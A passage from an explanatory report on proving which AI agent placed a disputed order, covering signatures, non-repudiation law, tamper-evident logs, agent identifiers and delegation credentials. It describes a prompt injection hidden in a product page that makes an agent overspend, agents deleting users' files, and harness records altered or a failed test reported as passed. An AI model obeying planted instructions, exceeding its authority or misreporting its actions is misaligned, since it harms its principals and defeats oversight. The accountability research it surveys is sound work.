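This example uses small numbers to show how signing works in RSA, one of the approved methods. Suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is (33, 7), and the hash of the order is 4. The signing service raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The supplier raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the hash of the order, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the order so that its hash was 9, the check would fail.

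Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. NIST therefore requires a number of at least 2,048 bits (about 617 digits), which no published method can factor in practice on an ordinary computer. Real systems also pad the hash before signing it.

Under NIST's standard, the supplier must verify the signature mathematically and also have assurance of the signer's identity, the public key's validity, and the signer's possession of the private key at the time of signing. Without these assurances, a forger doesn't need to break the cryptography. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The usual safeguard is a certificate, in which a trusted organisation links a name to a public key and signs the link.

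A valid signature on the copper order therefore proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. "Access" is more accurate than "possession" because the signing service holds the key.

Some systems that authenticate messages don't prove even this much to an outsider. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tags messages with a secret key that the user and a gateway share, because this is faster than a public-key signature. But the gateway could have made any valid tag itself, so a tag isn't proof to an outside adjudicator who doesn't trust the operator. If the wholesaler and the supplier had shared a key, the supplier could have written the copper order itself.

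### From the key to somebody's intention

To show who was behind the order, the supplier has to connect the key to a named party's credential, the credential to the instance that used it, the instance to the instruction it followed, and the instruction to a person's intent. Any of these connections can fail even if the signature is valid.

If someone steals a signing key, a signature made with it no longer shows that the key's owner acted. According to *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), agents' signing keys are now typically stored in plain files, program settings or memory, where any process the agent can reach may read them. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts an ordinary access token, which works for anyone who captures it, with a token that needs a fresh signature from the private key for each request. The second kind protects against a thief who copied only the token,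 but not against one who also copied the key.

Several people or programs may also share a key with the owner's permission. NIST's December 2025 draft guidance on key management notes that people sometimes call this role-based authentication. A signature made with a shared key shows that an employee or program in that role signed, but the wholesaler may have no record of which one.

Even if only the purchasing agent could use the key, a signature would not show which of the agent's parallel copies made it. The supplier may not care, since it has a claim against the wholesaler either way, but an investigator who wants to know whether the spending cap was in the signing copy's context has to identify that copy. Giving each copy its own identifier would help.

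The right instance may also have followed an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. For example, someone could hide text in a product page instructing any purchasing agent that reads it to order $180,000 of wire. If the agent obeyed, it would have placed the order itself, with its own key, but for a stranger's purposes. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

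Intention is the hardest to establish. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a signature can reliably prove that the holder of a key signed, but proving that a human understood and intended the particular result is an open problem. The model uses probabilistic reasoning to get from the approved task to a particular action, and this leaves no cryptographic record. On the paper's account, more cryptography won't solve this, so someone must approve each consequential action or formally prove that it falls within the original instruction.

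An approval has to cover the action the agent took, though. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve each outgoing email with an attachment. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in its chat window. But the agent's own software wrote the record of that confirmation, and the separate server that issues permissions has none for this email. A permission on that server naming the recipient and the hash of the attachment would be much better evidence, but it wouldn't show what the person understood when approving it. Similarly, a manager who clicked "yes" to "restock copper" on 2 March has not obviously approved a $180,000 order.

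A signature shows that a particular agent performed an action only if nobody else can use the agent's key. Some proposals claim more than this. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on an identity scheme in China, describes a signed record as non-repudiable evidence that a particular agent performed a particular action. *InterSAGE* (2026) tries to prevent others from using the key by storing it in the kernel, a protected core of the host software, so that the agent could disown a signed action only by claiming that the kernel was compromised. This makes the key much harder to copy, but a hijacked agent could still request a signature from the kernel.

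Arbel and colleagues argue that outsiders could check a signature to verify that a wire transfer was authorised, without deciding whether the same AI persists from one moment to the next. This is attractive because the check works even when the agent has no memory of the transfer. But the copper order exceeded the agent's authority even though it carries the right signature. A signature can't show that an order was authorised unless the system signs only authorised orders.

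### "Non-repudiation" in engineering and in law

Security engineers use the term non-repudiation for evidence that stops a party from credibly denying what it sent or signed. NIST's signature standard defines it as a service that lets a third party verify that data came from "a specific entity in possession of the private key". That definition is sensibly limited to possession of the key. NIST's *non-repudiation*, a glossary page with eleven definitions from US government documents, also includes a much stronger one, "the inability to deny responsibility for performing a specific act". A signature can't establish responsibility, because responsibility depends on facts about people that no signature contains.

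The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), describes non-repudiation as producing, keeping and checking evidence to help resolve disputes. It does not cover arbitration, and it states that non-repudiation is possible only within a defined security policy and legal environment. It also distinguishes evidence of origin from evidence of delivery. The supplier needs evidence of origin to show that the copper order came from the wholesaler, and evidence of delivery to show that its February warning about the insulation arrived.

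McCullagh and Caelli's *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (2000) explains that people can always dispute a signature in law, by claiming either that it is forged or that it is genuine but was obtained by fraud or undue influence. The party relying on a disputed signature normally has to prove that it is genuine. The paper objects that engineers use "non-repudiation" in a way that either reverses this burden or removes the right to dispute a signature at all, even though a successful check of a digital signature shows only which private key made it. A witness to a paper signature watches the person sign, but the organisation that issues a certificate vouches for a key and does not see who uses it.

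Slaw's *the myth of non repudiation* (2012) blames the stronger usage of "non-repudiation" on some engineers and on the marketing staff of companies that sell electronic signatures. Designers gave digital certificates a "non-repudiation" bit, an on-or-off setting. Later versions of the certificate standard renamed it "content commitment", which is closer to what a signature can express. NIST's draft guidance now warns that non-repudiation in key management differs from non-repudiation in law, where other elements also matter.

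Laws differ on who has to prove what. McCullagh and Caelli mainly criticize Article 13 of the UN Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), which they read as making the alleged signer prove a forgery. The article lets a recipient treat a message as the sender's if the recipient properly applied a checking procedure that the sender had agreed to. The recipient may also do so if the message came from someone whose relationship with the sender gave them access to the sender's method of identifying its messages, such as a clerk who copied the agent's key. The recipient loses this protection if it knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the message wasn't the sender's. Australia rejected the article, and its 1999 statute binds supposed senders only to messages they sent or authorized. The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act likewise leaves the supplier to prove that the order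 was the wholesaler's act, and the supplier can do this partly by showing how reliable the security procedure was.

In the European Union, the burden of proof depends on the kind of signature. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, a court can't reject an electronic signature as evidence merely because it is electronic. A "qualified" signature, which requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Under German procedural law, once a qualified signature is verified, only facts that raise serious doubts can undermine it.

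Under eIDAS, only a human being can be a signatory. Companies use electronic seals instead, and a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from the company. If a European wholesaler had given its purchasing agent a qualified seal, the wholesaler would need evidence to rebut that presumption. An ordinary signing key creates no such presumption, so the supplier would usually have to prove where the order came from.

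McCullagh and Caelli doubt that either burden is fair when the signing computer is insecure, because both the alleged signer and the recipient would struggle to prove whether malicious software made the signature and then deleted itself. They conclude that the law should require trustworthy signing equipment. Their argument applies even more strongly to an agent that signs unattended and later can't remember what it signed, because the wholesaler can't even offer an honest recollection in reply.

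### The agent or a thief?

Suppose the wholesaler claims that a thief got hold of the agent's key and placed the copper order. To compare the two explanations, an investigator can ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if the agent had signed, and how probable if a thief had. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the evidence should change the odds:

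*odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability if the agent signed ÷ probability if a thief signed)*

A valid signature is practically certain if the agent signed, and equally certain if a thief with the key did. The ratio is 1, so the signature leaves the odds exactly where they were. (It does almost eliminate the possibility that somebody without access to the key invented the order, since that person would have had practically no chance of producing a valid signature.)

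The April instance's failure to remember the order also doesn't show who signed it. An instance that started after 3 March with no note of the order wouldn't remember it, whoever had signed, so the wholesaler can't treat the missing memory as a sign of theft. A missing note would be some evidence of theft only if the agent reliably kept notes of its purchases.

We need other evidence to decide between the explanations. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the agent having signed, because it signs orders every day and thefts are rare.

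| Evidence | Probability if the agent signed | Probability if a thief signed | Ratio | Odds, agent to thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 to 1 |
| The session log has no entry for the order | 0.05 | 1 | 1/20 | 5 to 1 |
| The order came from an unfamiliar network address | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1/50 | 1 to 10 |
| The wire was to go to the wholesaler's own warehouse | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 to 1 |

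After all four pieces of evidence, the odds are even, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. The supplier would lose if it had to prove that the agent signed, and the wholesaler would lose if it had to prove theft.

We can multiply the ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we assume who signed, and they may not be. A network failure on 3 March could have moved the agent's traffic to a backup address and also stopped the harness from writing to its log. If that made the unfamiliar address as likely for the agent as for a thief, the address's ratio would rise from 1/50 to 1, and the final odds would be 50 to 1 that the agent signed. The investigator should therefore find out what else went wrong that day before counting both the address and the missing log entry as evidence of a thief.

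A log entry for the order would be strong evidence that the agent, not an outside thief, placed it. But the same entry would appear whether the agent acted on a genuine stock report or on an instruction hidden in a web page. To find out whether the agent was hijacked, the investigator needs the text that was in its context when it placed the order.

### Logs that reveal later changes

The missing log entry made a large difference in that calculation, so both companies need to know whether someone removed it afterwards. A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If the purchasing manager changes the price in the entry for 3 March, that entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, he has to recompute every later hash, which also changes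 the log's latest hash, called the head.

A manager with full control of the log can do that. *BioFirewall* (2026) acknowledges that an administrator can rewrite the chain in its own audit log from any point, or cut off its end, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people with less access. To detect tampering by the administrator, someone else must hold a copy of the head and the number of entries. If the wholesaler's bank had received both every evening, it could have exposed the manager who wiped the log on 10 April.

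*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters changed a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those to the final event because no later entry contained that event's hash. Adding a Merkle tree, whose hashes the system had committed to earlier, exposed all the changes. But a log can also be forked into two versions that are each internally valid, and neither method could detect this from one version alone. If the wholesaler showed one version to the supplier and another to its auditor, the supplier and auditor would discover the fork only by comparing their versions.

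A Merkle tree also lets someone check one entry without reading the whole log. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, the root. Suppose a log has eight entries and the copper order is entry 3. The wholesaler gives the supplier that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The supplier then does the following:

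1. It hashes entry 3.
2. It joins the result with the hash of entry 4 and hashes the pair.
3. It joins the hash of entries 1 and 2 with that result and hashes again.
4. It joins this with the hash of entries 5 to 8, hashes once more, and compares the answer with the root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log that produced the root. The proof needed three hashes because eight entries take three rounds of pairing (2³ = 8). A million entries take 20 rounds (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The supplier never sees the other 999,999 entries. The proof is reliable only if the supplier, or someone it trusts, received the root before the wholesaler had a reason to change the log.

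These methods long predate AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps through Crosby and Wallach's efficient tree structures to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses Merkle trees at internet scale.

### What an intact log can leave out

If its root or head is trustworthy, a tamper-evident log can show that an entry existed by a certain time, where it stood in the sequence, and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the entry is true or that the harness logged everything the agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about companies that sign records of their own agents' actions. The signature commits the company to the record's accuracy but doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened.

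*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a coding agent's harness kept a hash chain over its own record while writing falsehoods into it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as expected, because it protected whatever the harness had written, whether or not it was true.

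Records can also be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified research agent, SWE-agent, 28 times with one model and found that the records of 19 runs were missing tool calls the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither event. In the 16 agent frameworks they audited, they found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

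Zhao proves that signatures and hash chains can't fix this. The wholesaler's agent might place two orders, both under the spending cap, and log both. Or it might also place a third order for $180,000 and not log it. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from it alone which happened. Signing the log doesn't help, because leaving out an order changes none of the signed entries.

One authentic order for $180,000 disproves the claim that every order stayed under the cap, no matter how many other records are missing. To support the claim, the wholesaler needs evidence that would have revealed any order over the cap, such as records from an independent gateway that every order had to pass through.

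*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines agent non-repudiation as a property of a record that has an entry for every action of a chosen kind. Each entry must establish which agent acted, the action's input and output, and its place in the sequence, so that nobody can later deny or alter any of these undetected. The definition is good, but the paper lists a hash chain as one way to satisfy it, overlooking that a chain can protect only the entries that exist. Something else has to make sure that every action gets an entry.

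A second record, written by a separate program, can help reveal whether the harness's record was altered. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the harness and the model, and also recorded the processes the agent started and the files it changed. They checked this second record and the harness's record against each other. Using rules they had fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

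The method had weaknesses too. In a separate test, a model that knew the rules got all 35 of its attempts past the first version by reusing genuine sentences. When the experimenters made a harness put false information in what it sent the model as well as in its record, the false information entered the ledger of model traffic. The separate record of processes still exposed it in all 11 runs where a failed test had been reported as passed.

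The person who runs the agent could also rewrite the ledger, so a copy outside that person's control is more valuable. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. In the copper case, the provider's copies, if they still exist, could show what text the model received on 3 March and whether its output included a request to place the order. The supplier's system already holds a second record of the order, but it doesn't show why the agent placed it.

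When two records disagree, it may remain unclear who acted. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments, and the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question undecided until another record identifies the sender. That seems right, because the gateway record proves that the fourth email went out but can't prove who sent it when the account is shared.

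### Hardware keys and trusted timestamps

A hardware keystore is a device that signs data without releasing the private key. A thief can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, so he has to break into the wholesaler's systems and send requests to the device from there. Doing so tends to leave traces, and he can no longer send requests once the wholesaler cuts off his access. In the likelihood example, a hardware keystore would make theft less probable from the start and give the investigator more evidence to look for, but the valid signature would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.

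The device doesn't help with hijacked agents, because it can't distinguish a request the operator intended from one an attacker planted in a web page. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* therefore adds checks before the device signs. If the operator has committed in advance to a particular document, software compares its hash with the hash of the document the agent submits. Otherwise, the system asks a person to approve the request. The wholesaler couldn't have committed in advance to the exact copper order, since the quantity depended on stock levels, so under this design someone would have had to approve the $180,000.

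*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests a different check, in which the agent must attach a mathematical proof that its action satisfies stated constraints. That would suit a spending cap, which is easy to state precisely, but "order only what the business needs" would be much harder to write as a constraint.

Timestamps address the problem of unreliable dates. An ordinary signature doesn't prove when somebody made it, because any date in the order comes from a computer whose clock may be wrong. If the signing service's clock ran two hours slow on 3 March, it would record 11 a.m. for a signature made at 1 p.m., and the agent would seem to have signed before the noon compaction removed its spending cap. An investigator might then blame the model for ignoring an instruction it no longer had.

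A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority, which receives the hash of the signed order, adds the time and signs both. The timestamp shows that the order existed by then, though it may have been signed earlier. This matters most after a theft. If the wholesaler discovers on 5 March that someone has stolen the key and cancels it, the thief can still sign an order on 10 March and date it 3 March. A supplier whose order was timestamped on the afternoon of 3 March can show that it was signed before the key was cancelled. The timestamp doesn't show that the agent signed the order, since the thief may already have had the key. Under eIDAS, the date and time on a qualified timestamp are presumed accurate.

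Timestamps may become more important as signatures age. NIST doesn't expect the methods in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, and a transition to others is under way. Someone with such a computer could work out an old private key from the public one and use it to sign new orders backdated to 2026. A timestamp that the computer couldn't forge would distinguish the genuine orders from the forged ones. The copper dispute will probably be over long before then, but a thirty-year supply contract signed by the same agent might still be in force.

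## How could identifiers tie an action to an instance and a responsible person?

The signature on the copper order shows which key signed it. To trace that key to a company that can pay, the supplier needs a record, made before the dispute, of whose key it was and what its holder was allowed to do. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several kinds of agent identifier to provide such a record.

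An identifier could name the model, the deployed agent, the instance or the principal. The model's name would identify the network that produced the text of the order, but many other customers may run the same model. The deployed agent's name would identify the wholesaler's purchasing system, but not a particular run of it. An instance identifier would identify the run that placed the order, and so the log that an investigator should open. The supplier could use the principal's name to determine whom to bill.

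Nobody can reliably work out a missing name from the others. If the order names only the wholesaler, an investigator can't tell which of several parallel copies of the agent signed it. If the order carries only an instance number, the supplier may be unable to connect it to a company. Flanagan reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that engineers discussed a similar problem in San Francisco in November 2026, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The engineers have not always clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

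Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for a link from an AI action to a responsible human or company. This link can work even if nothing in the agent lasts from one month to the next. A "thick identity" would require the agent itself to last long enough to bear duties and sanctions.

### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving individual instances of an AI system their own IDs. It compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. The company that runs the AI system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID. Each ID would include a unique string, with one part for the system and one for the instance. It would also link to information such as the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and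 the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

Under this scheme, a new chat gets a new ID, while a saved chat that the user reloads keeps its old one because its history still affects how it behaves. The April instance started with a fresh context, so its ID would differ from the March instance's. A session that went through compaction would presumably keep its ID. The paper mentions in a footnote that an identifier could instead cover an instance between two given times. That would distinguish the run before the noon compaction from the run after it, which would matter most to someone investigating the copper order.

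The supplier's system would receive the ID along with the order, and auditors or regulators could obtain it later. Some of the linked information, such as the user's identity, might be available only to government authorities. The ID would also have to resist forgery. Encryption can stop an attacker from changing an ID on its way to the supplier, and the issuer's signature can help the supplier detect a fake one. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different instance, the issuer would have to bind the ID cryptographically to the output of the instance it was issued for.

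In one of the paper's examples, a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls, perhaps through several AI providers. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could try to trace internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save them time.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with some of the same authors, separates the agent's ID from "identity binding", checking who a person or company is and linking them to the agent or its actions. Its analogy is a car's licence plate, which shows other drivers a number that a registry connects to a person. A trusted intermediary could likewise hold the wholesaler's name and release it only when somebody had a good reason to ask.

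An ID could also carry certificates, for example one stating that an auditor reviews the agent's actions. But certificates can be unreliable. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't.

### Credentials that state what an agent may do

A seller can know whose agent placed an order without knowing whether the agent had permission. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want a seller to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar.

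The design uses three pieces of signed data, called tokens. An identity provider, the service that checks the user's login, issues a token about the user. A second token describes the agent, which the user has registered with the identity provider. The user then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act. It should also contain an expiry date or a way to check whether the user has cancelled it. Any seller that trusts the identity provider can check all three tokens.

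*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another proposal, includes a completed token for an email assistant. The token identifies the model, its version and provider, the instance, and the user who delegated the task. It lets the assistant view a calendar and read and draft emails, but doesn't list permission to send them. It expires after 24 hours.

The wholesaler's cap failed because it was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* recommends putting limits into machine-readable rules that ordinary software enforces, so that the limits still hold if someone tricks the model. Since most people can't write such rules, a language model could translate a plain-English instruction into a formal rule for the user to check. The system could also ask a person to approve unusual actions, although people who see too many requests tend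 to approve them without reading them.

Delegation gets harder to check when an agent passes work to a sub-agent. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, holds that each step should only be able to narrow the authority it passes on. An agent that may spend $50,000 could let a sub-agent spend $20,000 but not $60,000. With most current tokens, an outside company can't verify that this rule was followed and has to rely on the token's issuer to enforce it.

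*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The paper proposes four kinds of record for finding out which agent went wrong. They cover what the user asked for, what each agent did, what authority each passed on, and how permissions changed. Every record would carry the same trace number. The airline would also keep its own record of the request as it arrived, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the agents' accounts.

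### Tracing the copper order

Suppose the wholesaler had used a system like this, and its purchasing agent had given the copper order to a sub-agent. In this invented example, the AI provider issues the sub-agent's identifier at 12:50 p.m. on 3 March:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, February version |
| Deployed agent | The wholesaler's purchasing agent |
| Instance | Run 0303-B |
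| Created by | Run 0303-A |
| Principal | Account W-17 at an identity provider |
| Public key | Key B |

Two delegation credentials connect the sub-agent to the wholesaler:

| | Wholesaler to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with | The key of account W-17 | Key A |
| Gives authority to | The holder of key A | The holder of key B |
| Permission | Order stock from approved suppliers | Order copper wire from this supplier |
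| Limit per order | None stated | None stated |
| Valid | 1 January to 30 June | 3 March, 12:50 to 1:30 p.m. |
| Refers to | (nothing earlier) | Hash of the wholesaler's credential |

The sub-agent signs the $180,000 order at 1 p.m. and sends it to the supplier with all three documents. In April, when the wholesaler doesn't recognise the order, the supplier can trace it as follows:

1. The signature on the order verifies with key B, which the identifier links to run 0303-B.
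2. The sub-agent's credential gives the holder of key B permission to order copper wire from this supplier at that time. The signature on this credential verifies with key A.
3. The wholesaler's credential gives the holder of key A permission to order stock. Its hash matches the one in the sub-agent's credential, and the wholesaler had not cancelled it by 3 March.
4. The identity provider confirms that account W-17 belongs to the wholesaler.

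None of these steps depends on what an instance remembers. They show that the order came through an agent the wholesaler had authorised to buy stock, unless someone stole one of the keys. The wholesaler's signed credential would also help the supplier prove apparent authority.

The wholesaler can also use the identifier to find the right logs. Run 0303-B's log should show how the sub-agent placed the order, and run 0303-A's should show what the purchasing agent asked for and whether the noon compaction had already removed the cap. The credentials don't contain this information, and they don't show whether the purchasing manager noticed the blank limit when signing.

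If the manager had entered $50,000 as the limit and the supplier had still accepted the order, the same documents would help the wholesaler by proving that the supplier had received notice of the limit.

The sub-agent's credential expired on the afternoon of 3 March, but in April the supplier only has to show that the credential was valid at 1 p.m. that day. Deleted records are a bigger problem. If the AI provider erased instance IDs after 30 days and the supplier had kept no copy, nobody could complete the first step when the demand arrived on day 42. Chan and colleagues don't specify how long records should be kept, but they point out that financial institutions already have to keep records for set periods.

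### China's split between two agencies

In the copper example, the supplier learns the wholesaler's name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese system designed to hide an agent owner's name from every business that deals with the agent, while still letting the authorities find the name.

A person who wants to link an agent to their identity first goes through a check by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial scan. The ministry then sends a reference number, without the person's name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The ministry can match the number to the person's name but not to their agents, while the center can match it to the agents but not to the name. A third body, which manages China's .cn internet addresses, gives each agent a public address and has neither of these records.

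The agent receives a credential confirming that a verified person or organisation stands behind it. When a service requires accountability, the agent presents a fresh proof with each call, and the service keeps it. To identify the owner, a legal authority must first compel the State Information Center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to say whose it is, so only that authority sees both pieces of information. A supplier with an unpaid bill couldn't look up the owner's name itself and would have to persuade the authorities to begin a trace.

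The paper concentrates on individuals because a company's identity is largely public, so the system would do less to protect a wholesaler than a person running an agent from home. If the principal is a company, the state's business registration service, rather than the ministry, verifies its identity.

Regulations in force since July 2025 already govern the ministry's identity service, which normally confirms that a user is genuine without giving a website the user's name. According to the paper, no law requires anyone to link an agent to this system. The designers added the method of splitting the link between a person and an agent themselves. They reported that they had built the agent system, were testing it internally and had scheduled a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, but they gave no operating figures. They also disclosed that the first author heads a company with a stake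 in the joint venture that runs the system, and that the other authors work for institutions involved in it.

The split protects people from businesses and from either agency acting alone, but much less from the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and nothing technical stops an authority from improperly compelling both. The system doesn't notify people when the authorities identify them, and no single body can combine the two agencies' logs to check for abuse. The paper concedes that a cryptographic design, in which several parties must use their keys together to reveal a name, would resist abuse better.

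In this system, sub-agents that use the same connecting software as their parent also share its key, so tracing a forgotten act would identify the owner but not the instance that acted.

### Standards work and present use

Few of these designs are in general use. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a community group. Such groups are explicitly not meant to produce specifications, according to the foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI*. The group has since advised NIST on agent security (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026).

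NIST itself is at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or change with each task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The planned project covers agents inside a company, where the company can control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so at first it wouldn't help a supplier identify a stranger's purchasing agent. In mid-November the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

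The IETF's work on tracing delegation is called AUDIT. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) proposed a session that might lead to a formal working group. The IETF declined the proposal on 6 July, according to its history of the request (2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their architecture in September, and AUDIT got a session at the November meeting that Flanagan attended. The architecture is still an individual draft with no formal standing as a standard, and they describe its field names as placeholders.

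Firms such as Okta and Ping Identity sell systems that companies can use internally to register each agent and link it to a human or company, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which relies on the vendors' own materials. Much less is available for use between companies. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically. There seems to be no public count of agents with verified identifiers.

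OAuth is designed for cases where a person is there to give consent and one program then contacts one service. *AI Identity* warns that companies that apply it unchanged to agents end up either letting the agent reuse a person's token or giving it a long-lasting key with broad permissions. If the copper order had gone through the purchasing manager's token, the supplier's records might show that the manager placed it, with no sign that software was involved.

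### Privacy, cost and evasion

Agent identifiers could reveal far more about people than ordinary web tracking does. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal all of this, while a list of the airline websites they visited would reveal little. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, services could combine what they knew about that person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

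Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving an agent a different identifier for each service, and publishing only a hash of a conversation while storing the text elsewhere. Both would help, but somebody still has to keep a record linking the agent to its user, and could leak or misuse it. Separate identifiers also make it harder to notice that one agent is causing trouble at many services.

The need for privacy depends heavily on what an agent is doing. A wholesaler that orders $180,000 of wire in its own name loses little by proving who it is, but a person looking up a medical condition could lose a lot. Chan and colleagues therefore favour limited experiments with IDs, mainly where an AI system makes large payments or contacts people, and would still let agents without IDs use services. This approach seems sensible, since sellers already ask large customers who they are.

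Cost is a more serious objection for people who run their own agents, because no AI provider would issue IDs for those agents and services might lock them out. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, which automated the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, as a model for a similar service for agents. Building on existing login standards would also save money, because the software for renewing and cancelling credentials already exists. But an ID isn't much use until other companies' systems can read it, so the first companies to adopt IDs would pay for them before gaining much.

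People who want to avoid identification could use open-weight models, which anyone can download. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can run and modify these models without oversight by the original developer, and puts the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models. A rule requiring developers to build in identifiers would therefore miss many of the agents that most need identifying.

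The requirement would work better if it applied to the service the agent wants to use. A supplier can refuse any large order that lacks a verified principal, whichever model produced it, and a telephone company can refuse to connect an unidentified agent's calls. This suits purchases because a buyer needs the seller's cooperation. It won't stop an agent that breaks into a computer, and it may not catch one that poses as a human customer. Someone with a valid ID could also lend it to someone else.

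### When the named person had no control

A chain of credentials can lead to a real person who had little to do with what happened. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* expects fraudsters to pay or coerce people into registering agents for them, because every system of real-name registration has produced a market in verified accounts. The Chinese system makes this easier because it checks each person's identity only once and then lets them link any number of agents. Investigators could then correctly trace an agent to the registered person and still have to find whoever was giving the instructions.

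The same thing can happen inside an honest company. In the copper example, the purchasing manager's account signed the credential, but an engineer may have decided how the agent stored its spending cap, and a director may have ordered both to get the system running by January. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would let an agent's record name several parties, including the employee who uses it, the managers who review its work and the company. It also says that linking someone to an agent can be useful even if they aren't fully responsible for what the agent does.

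Naming the company as principal, as the sample credential does, avoids much of this unfairness. The wholesaler chose the software and gains from its purchases, and it can work out internally who made the mistake. But a dishonest owner could register the agent to a company with no assets, and every signature in the chain would still be valid. So before shipping $180,000 of wire, the supplier should check that the company named in the credential can pay for it.

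## Can a later instance explain what an earlier one did?

Most people whose agent has done damage ask it why, and they usually get a fluent answer. A coding agent that had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes told its user "I broke something" and apologised (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, 2026). Another agent, assigned to renumber pages, deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, then wrote "I deleted your files through my own carelessness" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

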